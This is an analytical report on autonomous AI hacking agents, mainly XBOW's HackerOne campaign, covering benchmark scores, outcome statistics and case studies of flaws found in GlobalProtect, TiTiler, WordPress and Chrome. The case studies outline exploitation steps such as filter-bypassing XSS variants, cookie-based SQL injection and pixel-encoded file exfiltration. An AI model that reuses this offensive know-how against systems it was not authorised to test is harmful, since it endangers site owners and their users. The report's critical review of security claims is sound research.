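Planting canaries by hand takes time for every application, so Dolan-Gavitt suggested using agents to plant them in future work. The Redmine result shows that an agent can break an access rule once somebody has marked the boundary. But it is a single success, and XBOW has not said how many other applications it tested this way without finding anything.

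### What newer models added

XBOW replaced the 104 challenges with a harder set, taken from open-source projects in which it had already found flaws. It runs the vulnerable version of each project and points an agent at one part of the site. It tells the agent which class of flaw to look for and usually allows 80 actions to demonstrate it. In spring 2025, the success rate on these tasks rose from 25% to 40% and then to 55%. Ziegler credits much of this to "alloys", agents that switch at random between two companies' models within one conversation, so that each model can contribute ideas the other would not produce.

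GPT-5 raised the rate from 55% to 79% in August 2025. de Moor and Ziegler wrote that the model more than doubled their agent's performance, but their measurements give different answers:

- On the benchmark, the success rate rose by a factor of 1.4, while the failure rate fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%.
- On live HackerOne targets, the GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many sites in the same time.
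- One run with GPT-5 found 70% of the older agent's vulnerabilities, against 23% the other way round. If both percentages describe the same two sets of findings, GPT-5 found about three times as many.

"Doubling" is a reasonable summary of the live results, but de Moor and Ziegler gave no counts of sites or vulnerabilities. The comparison was also short, and the GPT-5 run was a week after the other run.

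In its own tests, OpenAI had found GPT-5 about as good at hacking exercises as its predecessor, o3. According to XBOW, this is because a model needs a specialised system around it to show its full ability. Dhakal and colleagues' results suggest that on small challenges such a system helps less than a better model does. MAPTA's published score was 10 percentage points above the average for plain Codex with the same model, GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's was 5 points above Codex with GPT-5.2. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in plain Codex added 25 points. The comparison is rough because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems and allowed more spending on the newer models.

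XBOW's tests in 2026 show further gains. In April, Ziegler (2026) reported in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18%, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. In May, Ziegler found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer than Opus 4.6, which would also put it at about 10%. In July, XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle of the AI Security* reported that xAI's Grok 4.5 solved about 93% within a fixed number of actions, slightly more than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But with a large enough budget, GPT-5.5 solved slightly more than Grok 4.5.

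These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. GPT-5 failed on 21% of the benchmark in August 2025 but on 40% in April 2026, so XBOW must have changed the tasks or the conditions. The posts also give percentages without the number of vulnerabilities tested. More importantly, the set contains only flaws that XBOW has found before. A flaw that none of its agents has found can't count as a miss, so the miss rate on an unfamiliar website is probably higher than 10%.

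The results without source code matter most for bug bounties, where hunters rarely have it. GPT-5.5 without the code outperformed GPT-5 with it. Ziegler also tested models that could read the code but not interact with the running site. Taking away the site hurt performance more than taking away the code, even though every flaw in the set is visible in the code. An agent can use the site to test a guess, see why it failed and correct it.

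Model rankings depend on whether the tester limits actions, text output or spending. Ziegler (2026), in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 looked worse than Opus 4.6 under a fixed number of actions because it took smaller steps. With equal limits on text output, Opus 4.7 found more. Under a spending limit of about $1 per task, Grok 4.5 solved roughly 75% of the benchmark, and its nearest rivals solved about 65%. Ziegler said in CyberScoop's August 2026 report on XBOW's tests, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that cheap models can now overtake expensive ones because users can afford to run them for longer. Six months earlier, he said, an open-source model would have got lost on a long task.

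### Independent trials

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws that had earned real bounties of between $10 and $30,485. The flaws were in 25 open-source systems, not all of them web applications, which the researchers rebuilt for the test. The agents had the source code and, where relevant, user accounts.

In the hardest task, an agent had to find a flaw without any hint and write a working exploit. The researchers ran the exploit against the vulnerable version and against versions that each had one flaw repaired. If it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on a repaired one, the agent had found the flaw repaired in that version. This method works even for access control flaws. For example, a flaw in the AI developer platform Lunary let a user delete someone else's project, and the exploit succeeded until the researchers added the missing permission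 check.

With up to three attempts per task on BountyBench, the best of eight agents found 5 of the 40 flaws, and the others found zero to two each. When the agents received the full bounty report, the best one exploited 27, so discovery was much harder than exploitation. XBOW's own benchmark falls between these two tasks because its agents know the class of flaw and where to look. BountyBench may undercount discoveries, since an agent that found a real flaw outside the 40 would usually get no credit. The models date from early 2025, so the results are a baseline for later progress rather than a guide to current ability.

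*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with ten professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked each professional to work for at least 10 hours and paid them $2,000. They also built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor directs many sub-agents and a separate component checks findings before submission. They counted its first 10 hours of work. The researchers and the university's IT staff checked each participant's submissions.

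| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Validity rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |
| All ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 97% | – |

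The better version of ARTEMIS came second by score, which rewards severe and technically difficult findings. It came third by number of valid findings, behind two professionals with 13 each. The two ARTEMIS runs were less accurate than the professionals, with 7 invalid findings out of 22 compared with 2 out of 71. The agents also struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. Each version ran only once, on one network, so a repeat could change the ranking.

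This trial also qualifies the conclusion that the model matters more than the system around it. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's small hacking challenges in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the simpler CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS could divide the work and keep going. MAPTA, which had solved 80 of XBOW's 104 challenges, refused the task and found nothing. A specialised system seems to help most when the target is large and the search is long, as in a bug bounty program.

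Newer trials have used harder targets, though they cover hacking in general and not just websites. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference too small to show which is better. No earlier model had completed it.

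The security company Irregular, which evaluates models with OpenAI, tests them on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model has to work out for itself where and how to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty levels are a poor guide to how often a model succeeds. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, Elite.

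## XBOW's reports on HackerOne in 2025

On HackerOne, XBOW's agents attacked live websites without access to their source code, and the program owners, not XBOW, made the final decision on each report. XBOW published its outcome figures in June 2025, when it announced that it had reached first place in the US. By then, owners had accepted about half of the reports they had judged.

### From eleventh place to first

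XBOW began trying its system on bug bounty programs in autumn 2024, while still developing it. On 17 December, in a post that Ewan Mellor shared, the company wrote that it had reached 11th place in the US after three months. Prins's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* says HackerOne's first hackbots began operating in February 2025, under special rules. XBOW's earliest reports therefore came before the platform formally welcomed such systems.

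The first place that XBOW announced on 24 June 2025 was for one quarter and one country. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied by the site frontpage, one reader checked XBOW's profile and saw "a different picture". Another explained that XBOW led the United States leaderboard for the second quarter of 2025. Prins confirmed that the leaderboard measured reputation, and TechSpot (2025) reported that XBOW's score was nearly 25% higher than its closest human competitor's.

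The result surprised XBOW because it had no "buffer of untriaged reports from previous quarters". Established hunters start a quarter with older reports in the queue, which can earn points once triaged, while XBOW had to earn nearly all its points from new reports.

On 18 August, Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had reached the top of the global ranking for the second quarter just before the Black Hat security conference early that month. He didn't explain why a ranking for April to June was still changing in August. HackerOne was also separating companies from individual hunters on its leaderboards that summer, and Waisman didn't say whether XBOW led a combined list or a list of companies.

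During the conference week, XBOW ran its system in public against real HackerOne targets. In *Black Hat & DEF CON*, Waisman (2025) reported dozens of vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit. He did not include the target owners' verdicts on these reports, so the demonstration adds little to the June figures.

### What people did

XBOW called its findings "fully automated", although people helped interpret the programs' rules and reviewed every report before submission. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, similarly said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the system works alone once someone gives it a web address and perhaps a login.

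Engineers also improved the system between runs. De Moor said the team treated a task that took more than 100 attempts as a sign that the model needed adjusting. This is ordinary software development and doesn't make any single finding less automatic, but skilled people were tuning the system throughout the period in which it built its record, partly in response to what happened on HackerOne.

The review before submission matters more for the validity figures. XBOW's security researchers include Diego Jurado, whom XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado* calls one of the world's top bug bounty hunters. People with that experience can recognise a weak report quickly and guess which reports an owner will reject.

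XBOW has not said how many findings the reviewers held back. If they discarded one false finding for every four they submitted, the agents' own validity rate would be a fifth lower than the published one. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of vulnerability. If he meant the rate before human review, the reviewers had few false findings to remove, but this is unclear from the article.

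Some poor reports also got past the reviewers. XBOW's own team closed most of the 36 reports listed as not applicable, so people at the company changed their minds about them after submission.

### How owners judged the reports

XBOW gave the status of its reports as of late June:

| Status | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review by the program owner | 125 | 12.0% |
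| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |
| Total | 1,044 | 100% |

The post gives a total of "nearly 1,060" submissions, so about 16 reports are missing from the list. They may have been in a state that XBOW left out, such as Needs More Info. *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard* (Abdullahi, 2025), published two days later, gives 132 resolved reports instead of 130. Neither difference changes the percentages much.

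Leaving aside the 158 new and pending reports, 886 had a verdict. Several different success rates follow from the same figures:

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports accepted as new, valid flaws | 433 of 886 with a verdict | 49% |
| The same, leaving out duplicates | 433 of 678 | 64% |
| Reports that probably described a real flaw, new or not | 641 of 886 | 72% |
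| Probable real flaws that were already known | 208 of 641 | 32% |
| Reports that had led to a completed fix | 130 of 1,044 | 12% |

A program owner deciding whether to allow XBOW would care most about how many of its reports identify new flaws to fix. About half of the reports did, but staff also had to assess the other 453.

The 72% figure is a better measure of the agents' technical ability, since a hunter who reports a real flaw after someone else has still found it. It is probably a little too high, because some duplicates may match reports that the owner considered harmless. In the Hacker News discussion, XBOW's Dolan-Gavitt said that there was no real way to avoid duplicates when another researcher had reported the same flaw at the same time, which is true of any hunter. Still, somebody else had already found, or the owner already knew about, nearly a third of the flaws that XBOW probably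 found.

The 12% figure reflects the owners' actions more than XBOW's performance. According to XBOW, most of the 303 triaged reports were with VDPs that had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. The company also wrote that around 45% of its findings were awaiting resolution, which is close to the 44% given by adding up the triaged, new and pending reports (461 in total). XBOW presented this as a sign of the findings' "volume and impact", but it is weak evidence of impact, because owners tend to fix the most dangerous flaws first and had not yet accepted some of the 461 reports.

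If owners rejected all 158 undecided reports, the acceptance rate would fall to 41%, and if they accepted them all, it would rise to 57%. The pending reports were probably more likely to be accepted than the new ones, since HackerOne reports are often marked pending after an analyst has reproduced the flaw.

The share of XBOW's reports judged valid also varied widely between programs, which an overall rate doesn't show. A Hacker News commenter found that 22 of its 24 closed reports at Walt Disney were valid (92%), but only 3 of 43 at AT&T (7%). As possible reasons, other commenters said that Disney's program pays no bounties and covers a great many sites, while AT&T's covers fewer sites, excludes more kinds of flaw and pays up to $5,000, which attracts more competition. Policies on closing reports also differ, and one commenter said that Snapchat never marks a report invalid.

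These observations come from forum users and cover 67 reports, but they suggest that XBOW's 49% rate depends heavily on which programs it chose. Rates for hunters who work on different programs aren't directly comparable.

### The claim that owners confirmed every report

The post that lists these outcomes also says that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real, actionable security issue. This can't be right, because owners had closed 209 reports as informative, and so not actionable. Another 36 were not applicable, and 158 had no verdict yet. Together, these are 403 of the 1,044 reports, or 39%.

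XBOW explained the informative reports by saying that many came from programs with restrictions, such as a ban on reports about third-party software or cache poisoning, so the flaws may well have been real. But reading the rules was part of XBOW's task, and both its software and its reviewers could have noticed the restrictions. One Hacker News commenter complained that XBOW was sending hundreds of reports that broke the programs' rules. That number is possible only if nearly all the informative reports broke the rules, and XBOW said only "many".

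The published data aren't enough to determine the share of false claims. If only the reports marked not applicable were wrong, the share was 4% of those with a verdict, which fits de Moor's range of 0 to 10%. If none of the reports marked informative described a real flaw either, it was 28%. The true share is probably much closer to 4%, given XBOW's validators and the restrictions it describes.

Dolan-Gavitt similarly wrote on Hacker News that all the reported vulnerabilities were real. Another user asked whether he meant that 100% of the reports had closed as valid. The copied discussion contains no direct answer, although he later said that reports were rejected because of policy restrictions and duplicates. Much of the disagreement is about what "real" means. An engineer may call a flaw real if it works as described, whereas an owner judging a report also considers scope, novelty and consequences.

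XBOW's post also mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", but a few lines later it counts about 1,060 submissions. The larger number may include findings that XBOW confirmed but never sent to HackerOne, or findings from work elsewhere. The post gives no breakdown of that number, so it is best left out of any assessment.

### How serious the flaws were

For the 90 days before the post, XBOW reported 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity issues. A third were high or critical, and 59% were medium. XBOW says program owners assigned these ratings.

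But the ratings add up to 885, and owners had accepted only 433 reports since XBOW began, so at least 452 of the ratings must belong to reports that owners had not accepted. Even if owners had rated every duplicate, at least 244 ratings would belong to reports that were informative, not applicable or still undecided. Some of the ratings probably came from XBOW when it submitted the reports, or from HackerOne's analysts. The figures are a reasonable guide to how serious the submissions looked, but they don't show that owners confirmed 54 critical flaws.

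XBOW submitted 885 reports in 90 days, almost ten a day. These made up more than four-fifths of everything it had sent to HackerOne by then, so the outcomes mostly reflect the agents XBOW used in spring 2025, before it moved to GPT-5 in August.

Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had a HackerOne score of around 17, which he said suggested a focus on low- and medium-severity issues. The number fits HackerOne's Impact score, an average per bounty that can't exceed 50. CyberScoop calls it a reputation score, but a hunter near the top of the leaderboard would have a far larger reputation score. An Impact score of 17 would result, for example, if four in five bounties were ordinary for the program that paid them and one in five was moderately above average. Impact leaves out VDPs, so it covers only XBOW's paid work.

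### Which types of flaw XBOW reported

XBOW's post lists remote code execution, SQL injection, XXE, path traversal, SSRF, XSS, information disclosure, cache poisoning and exposed secrets. It doesn't give the number of reports in each class, so readers can't tell which classes were common.

The only estimate of the mix of vulnerability types is second-hand. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), by a former security researcher who is building a competing company, cites a colleague who used the leaderboard's category filter while XBOW was on it. According to the colleague, XSS accounted for 90% of XBOW's score. That is a share of points, and the share of reports may differ. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that there were "definitely a lot of XSS", which he attributed to how common the flaw is, but added that many other findings were critical, including XXE, remote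 code execution and SQL injection.

XSS made up about half of XBOW's reports from the Docker Hub experiment, so a large share on HackerOne would not be surprising. A 90% share is harder to reconcile with the severity ratings. It would mean either that many of XBOW's XSS reports had high ratings or that its more serious findings earned few points.

Jurado and his colleague Joel Noguera were due to describe XBOW's bug bounty work at the DEF CON 33 conference in August, in a talk called *Prompt. Scan. Exploit*. Technical problems prevented speakers from showing their presentations. Waisman promised a recorded version, but his post gives no figures from the talk.

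The number of reports may also exceed the number of different flaws. XBOW found an XSS flaw in Palo Alto Networks' GlobalProtect, a remote access product that many companies run, and counted over 2,000 affected hosts. A hunter who finds such a flaw can report it to every program that has the product on its sites. XBOW hasn't said how often it did this, but the rejections for third-party software suggest that it happened.

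### What first place means

A Hacker News commenter called hinterlands made the main objection. Most of HackerOne's countless programs pay little, and the best hunters instead look for flaws that affect whole ecosystems, work for large technology companies or take consulting jobs. Many of the people who remain do bug bounties for extra income. A tool that systematically works through these programs can collect many points without competing with the best hunters. The co-founder of a company that makes tools for manual testing agreed, writing that nobody can live on unpaid programs, so the easy flaws there stay unfixed.

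XBOW's own figures support this. Most of the triaged reports went to VDPs, and at HackerOne's standard 7 points each, 303 triaged reports are worth 2,121 points. A hunter would need about 37 valid reports with the largest bounty bonus to earn as many. XBOW could keep these points for as long as a VDP left the flaw unfixed. The calculation is rough because some of those reports went to paid programs and reports to some VDPs may have earned no points.

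Other critics questioned how difficult the flaws were to find. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, told CyberScoop that XBOW's badges on HackerOne were for fairly basic types of flaw, which she called "surface material". Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such systems find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and confirm with software. Prins said that the tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, because business logic flaws are very hard for an AI to find.

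Some people also complained that it was unfair to rank XBOW, a company with investors and a staff of researchers, against individuals on the leaderboard. HackerOne accepted this and separated companies from individuals. Prins pointed out that many individual hunters also use AI, so the new division does not separate AI from people.

XBOW answered some of these objections. De Moor denied that the bugs XBOW found were shallow and said the company would publish more complex examples. Dolan-Gavitt explained that publication was being slowed by the need to get affected companies' permission to describe flaws in their systems. Jurado said XBOW cared more about reducing false positives than about finding as many flaws as possible. XBOW's *Cyber Defenders and Attackers Turn to AI* stresses that the ranking is based on vulnerabilities that companies accepted.

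Owners accepted 433 reports from a system that worked without source code on sites of widely varying age and design, which is the strongest part of the result. Hinterlands had doubts about the ranking but thought this was important. Websites are full of simple flaws that experts don't want to spend their days on, and consulting firms are too busy to find them all. A cheap tool that found them reliably would be valuable even if it never matched a leading expert.

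Waisman went much further, writing that first place proved that an AI "can indeed perform at the highest level of security research". The ranking doesn't show that, because it adds up points without measuring how hard each flaw was to find. A hunter who discovers two new attack techniques in a quarter could rank far below one who reports 300 ordinary XSS flaws. To compare XBOW with the best hunters, HackerOne would have to have them test the same programs for the same length of time, or at least compare their records on hard, well-paid targets. The only public results on such a target are from AT&T, where XBOW did poorly, with 3 valid reports out of 43.

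### Money, and the end of the campaign

De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run the system, which he called "quite compute intensive and not cheap". He gave neither amount. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* estimated from XBOW's profile in early 2026 that it had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since creating the account in February 2024. That averages at most about $92 for each of the 433 reports that owners had accepted by June 2025. The estimate may miss payments that the profile doesn't show, but an income this small is consistent with working largely on unpaid programs.

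Bounties were a secondary benefit for XBOW. It used HackerOne to test each new capability as soon as it was ready, and it kept records of its agents' work to improve its models. Customers and investors were also watching. Abdullahi reported XBOW's first place and its new $75 million funding round in the same article. Given funding on that scale, the publicity was probably worth far more to XBOW than the bounties.

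In his August post, Waisman announced that XBOW would stop trying to climb the leaderboard. He considered the original question, whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, "decisively answered". The company would now help customers test their software before release, when its flaws have not yet exposed anyone. XBOW would stay on HackerOne to try out its most experimental features. Waisman didn't mention the campaign's cost, but a company that spends more on computing than it earns in bounties has an obvious reason to stop once it has the publicity.

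XBOW continued to submit reports. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* reports that by early 2026, much the same freelance hunters as before were back at the top of the leaderboards. Many used AI, but the author's impression was that they still did most of the hard work themselves. XBOW's absence from the top is weak evidence about its ability, since it had stopped competing. Its rivals' absence is stronger evidence about theirs, because several companies had built similar systems by then and all of them had access to better models. They may have lacked the ability, or they may have made the same calculation about costs as XBOW.

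## Individual bugs that AI systems found in real products

HackerOne's totals show how many reports from XBOW were accepted by program owners, but not how hard the flaws were to find. After critics called the bugs it found shallow, XBOW published accounts of individual findings, including what its agents tried and where they failed. Other companies have since described flaws that AI helped them find in WordPress, at OpenAI and in Chrome.

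Such accounts show what an AI system can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. XBOW said it would write up some of its "favorite technical discoveries", and unsuccessful searches generally go unpublished. If an agent succeeds in 1 attempt in 1,000, a company that makes 10,000 attempts will have about ten successes to write about.

### Script injection in GlobalProtect

XBOW found the flaw in GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' virtual private network (VPN) product, during the HackerOne campaign. It pointed an agent at a GlobalProtect login page and told it to look for XSS. *Breaking the Shield* (Muñoz, 2025) describes how the agent read the page's scripts and found variables that might carry an attack, but couldn't control them through the web address. The agent then wrote a program to look for other pages on the server. The model could produce many of GlobalProtect's page names from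 its training data, and Muñoz thinks a human tester would have needed longer to collect them.

One of these pages returned a single line of XML, a structured data format, stating that there was no configuration. The line contained no visitor input, and Muñoz admits that he would have assumed the page was static and moved on. The agent guessed the names of parameters that a VPN product might accept, and the page returned the value of one of them unfiltered. Browsers handle XML more strictly than ordinary web pages, so the usual test scripts didn't run. The agent tried many variants until one ran, then found the same mistake in a second parameter and on a second page.

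A scanner that tests only visible parameters would have had nothing to test on that page. The agent succeeded through knowledge of the product and repeated attempts, without needing a new attack technique.

Palo Alto Networks' security advisory, *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS*, credits XBOW with discovering the flaw, a reflected XSS, and lists the fixed versions. The main danger is a phishing link that appears to belong to the employer's VPN portal. The flaw was widespread, but the company rates its severity as low (2.0 out of 10), or medium (5.5) for customers who use a feature called Clientless VPN. Palo Alto Networks knew of no malicious use.

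People chose the target and the class of flaw. They also had XBOW test the first remedy, a signature meant to let Palo Alto Networks firewalls block the attack. Muñoz reports that XBOW produced an exploit that bypassed the signature within a few minutes. The advisory supports this account, since the company has twice raised the signature version it recommends, most recently to cover more variants of the exploit.

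### SQL injection behind a geographic block

XBOW's *The Campaign Is Not Available in Your Country* describes how an agent told to look for SQL injection tested a promotional website that blocked visitors from other countries. The agent could hardly get into the site. It pretended to connect from Serbia and then to be a mobile phone. It also searched for hidden pages, most of which had the same block, and tried to register an account and guess a login. When all of this failed, it attacked the parameters it could reach, partly with sqlmap, an existing tool for finding SQL injection.

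The agent found an SQL injection flaw in the page that told visitors they couldn't take part. When it put an SQL fragment in a cookie, the server returned an error. The agent then confirmed the injection with timed requests.

The agent tried cookies because it had run out of other things to try, so the case is better evidence of persistence than of insight. Burp Scanner also tests cookies and might have found the flaw if its crawl had included that page. The outside confirmation is weaker than for GlobalProtect because XBOW thanks the program for a quick fix but names neither the program nor the severity, so readers can't check the account.

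### From a blind request to a file read in 48 steps

TiTiler is an open-source server that draws map tiles from geographic data. A user supplies the web address of a data file, and TiTiler fetches the file and returns an image. *Another Byte Bites the Dust* (Muñoz, 2025) describes how XBOW's agent used this feature to read private files on a server in an unnamed HackerOne program.

XBOW told its agent to look for server-side request forgery (SSRF) in a TiTiler server. The agent's goal was to make the server fetch a web page containing a flag. The server refused the agent's first request, but the agent found a public description of the server's functions and soon made the server contact a machine that XBOW controlled. This proved SSRF, but only the blind kind, in which the attacker can cause a request but can't see the response. When the agent directed the server to the flag page, the server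 returned an error message instead of the page's contents because TiTiler expected map data.

The agent spent most of the run on this obstacle. By step 21 it had found a type of map file that can refer to other files, but it couldn't see what those files contained. It then tried, in order, other ways of fetching the page, embedded program code, and an XXE attack. At step 41 it had the server treat the flag page as raw image data, and the server returned a tiny picture in which each pixel's brightness stood for one character. The agent's first decoding produced nonsense because the image format stores differences between neighbouring pixels, but it worked this out and recovered the flag. XBOW's coordinator then used the same method on files on the server's disk.

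The 48 steps include the failed attempts, and the finished attack is much shorter. A parallel run found the same flaw by a related route in 32 steps and less than 14 minutes. The step count therefore reflects the length of the search more than the complexity of the exploit. The search is still impressive, because the agent failed for about 20 steps in a row, used the error messages to learn how the software worked, and changed its approach without help.

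XBOW showed that it could read sensitive files, and HackerOne rated the finding critical, at 9.3 out of 10. TiTiler's maintainers closed XBOW's report and said they would not fix the issue. They pointed out that the behavior came from GDAL, the geographic software library TiTiler uses, and that GDAL's security guidance had described it since September 2024. Two days later, someone proposed a patch to GDAL to restrict the feature.

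Both judgments are reasonable, since a documented library feature can be a critical vulnerability when a public server lets strangers use it. However, the maintainers' reply means the agent had worked out how to exploit a known risk, which is a smaller achievement than finding an unknown one.

### WordPress and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a far more dangerous flaw in WordPress, which runs an estimated 500 million websites. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, gave the model the WordPress source code and asked it to find a way for an anonymous visitor to run code on the server. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), he explains that he adapted instructions OpenAI had published for solving a mathematical problem and let up to four agents work for at least six hours. He removed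 the software's change history so that the agents wouldn't spend time on old fixes. He also specified a typical installation because, in his experience, models sometimes assume conditions that an attacker couldn't create.

The agents reported an SQL injection in WordPress. WordPress can process several requests as a batch, and a bookkeeping error let one request through based on another's safety checks. Kues doubted the claim, so he set up a fresh WordPress site and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which it did within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to remote code execution. About four hours later, the model had a way to gain administrator privileges without cracking a password. Kues spent the next day working out what it had done.

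He put the cost at about $25, a share of his $200 subscription. That excludes his own time and any unsuccessful searches of other software, so it isn't the average cost of finding such a bug. Still, he used a model that anyone could subscribe to, without a specialised system like XBOW's.

Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress released fixes on 17 July for one critical and one high-severity flaw, and calls the combination the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core code in nearly a decade. According to Searchlight Cyber, two other security companies independently reproduced the attack. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* cites a warning from the security company Patchstack that attackers were actively exploiting the flaws.

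This was a white-box search, in which the agent reads the source code. Bug bounty hunters can rarely read a company's own code, but many websites run open-source software. A flaw that an agent finds in that code also affects live sites that run the software, even if their owners gave the agent no access.

A second WordPress finding is weaker evidence about AI. WordPress fixed an XSS flaw on the login screen in August 2026 and credits the finding to the team at pwn.ai, a company that sells AI penetration tests. University of Toronto's *Security advisory* rates the severity 8.9 out of 10, but adds that an attacker can run code on the server only if a logged-in administrator opens a prepared link. It also notes that the finding extends 2022 research by Paulos Yibelo. WordPress's announcement doesn't specify how much of the work the team's AI did.

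An attack on OpenAI in July 2026 got further into an organisation than any of these. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers from the security company Hacktron took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining a memory flaw in image software used by OpenAI's public forum with a mistake in its login system. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, they used one account to propose a change in OpenAI's internal code repository. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they spent less than $3,000 on Anthropic's Claude models and received a $6,500 bounty. The attack crossed several systems, as a real intrusion would, but it was carried out by people using AI rather than by an autonomous agent.

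### The Chrome exploit chain

In October 2026, XBOW described an attack on Google's Chrome browser, developed with AI assistance, that had earned it $250,000. A browser exploit like this one is a malicious page that attacks the computer of whoever opens it, whereas a web scanner attacks a site's server from outside.

Chrome has two main barriers against such pages, called sandboxes. The inner one contains damage within the part of Chrome that runs a page's scripts. The outer one separates the process that displays the page from the rest of the computer. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, explains how three bugs together got through both:

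| Part of Chrome | What the bug gave the attacker |
|---|---|
| V8, which runs JavaScript | Control of memory inside the inner sandbox |
| The decoder for animated WebP images | One chosen change to memory outside the inner sandbox |
| Crashpad, which handles crashes | The ability to run code outside the outer sandbox |

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. XBOW divided the work into parallel searches with narrower goals, such as escaping one sandbox, and a separate effort to combine the results. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and developed the stages of the exploit. Researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which bugs to combine. They also kept backup routes ready. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), published by the security news site The Hacker News,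 reports that they needed one when they learned that Google already knew about a bug in the chain.

XBOW built the chain between 2 and 7 August and spent roughly $40,000 on the model. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. But XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months, so the team started in August with experience that a new team would lack. Two months is a fairer figure to compare with his estimate, and it is still at most a third of the time.

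Google confirmed and fixed all three bugs and paid its first full-chain reward under rules introduced in April 2026. The reward was about six times the cost of the model, excluding salaries and the earlier months. XBOW's bounties on HackerOne, by contrast, had not covered its computing costs as of mid-2025.

Other Chrome exploits from 2026 also depended on a lot of human work. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five bugs that earned the security company $117,000. The chain took three months of part-time work with Gemini, Claude and Codex. In Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, from April, Claude Opus started with two bugs that were already public, but a researcher still spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends.

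The Chrome result is indirect evidence of how well hackbots perform. XBOW's agents had Chrome's source code, could attack their own copies without limit, and had experts correcting them. An agent searching a bounty program's live website usually has none of these advantages.

### The dispute over multi-step attacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The systems it reviewed ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an attack, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. It also stated that nobody had reported a real-world attack that was autonomous from start to finish. In the closest case it cited, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90%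 of the effort in an intrusion and left people only the critical decisions.

Ziegler replied for XBOW in March that these were weaknesses of single, general-purpose agents, not of systems like XBOW's that divide the work among many agents. His main example was the 48-step TiTiler case. He also described a benchmark exercise in which XBOW took 17.5 minutes to find a weakness in how an application encrypted its cookies and write a program that decrypted one. Dolan-Gavitt, who has taught offensive security at New York University, called this type of attack the hardest in his two-week unit on cryptography.

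Ziegler granted that the experts were writing about something larger than XBOW's work, a complete intrusion in which an attacker breaks in, moves from machine to machine, keeps access and steals data. XBOW works within a scope that the target's owner has agreed to and stops once it has proved a flaw. All 48 steps in the TiTiler case went into getting data out of one server, so the case doesn't show whether the agent could have carried out the rest of an intrusion.

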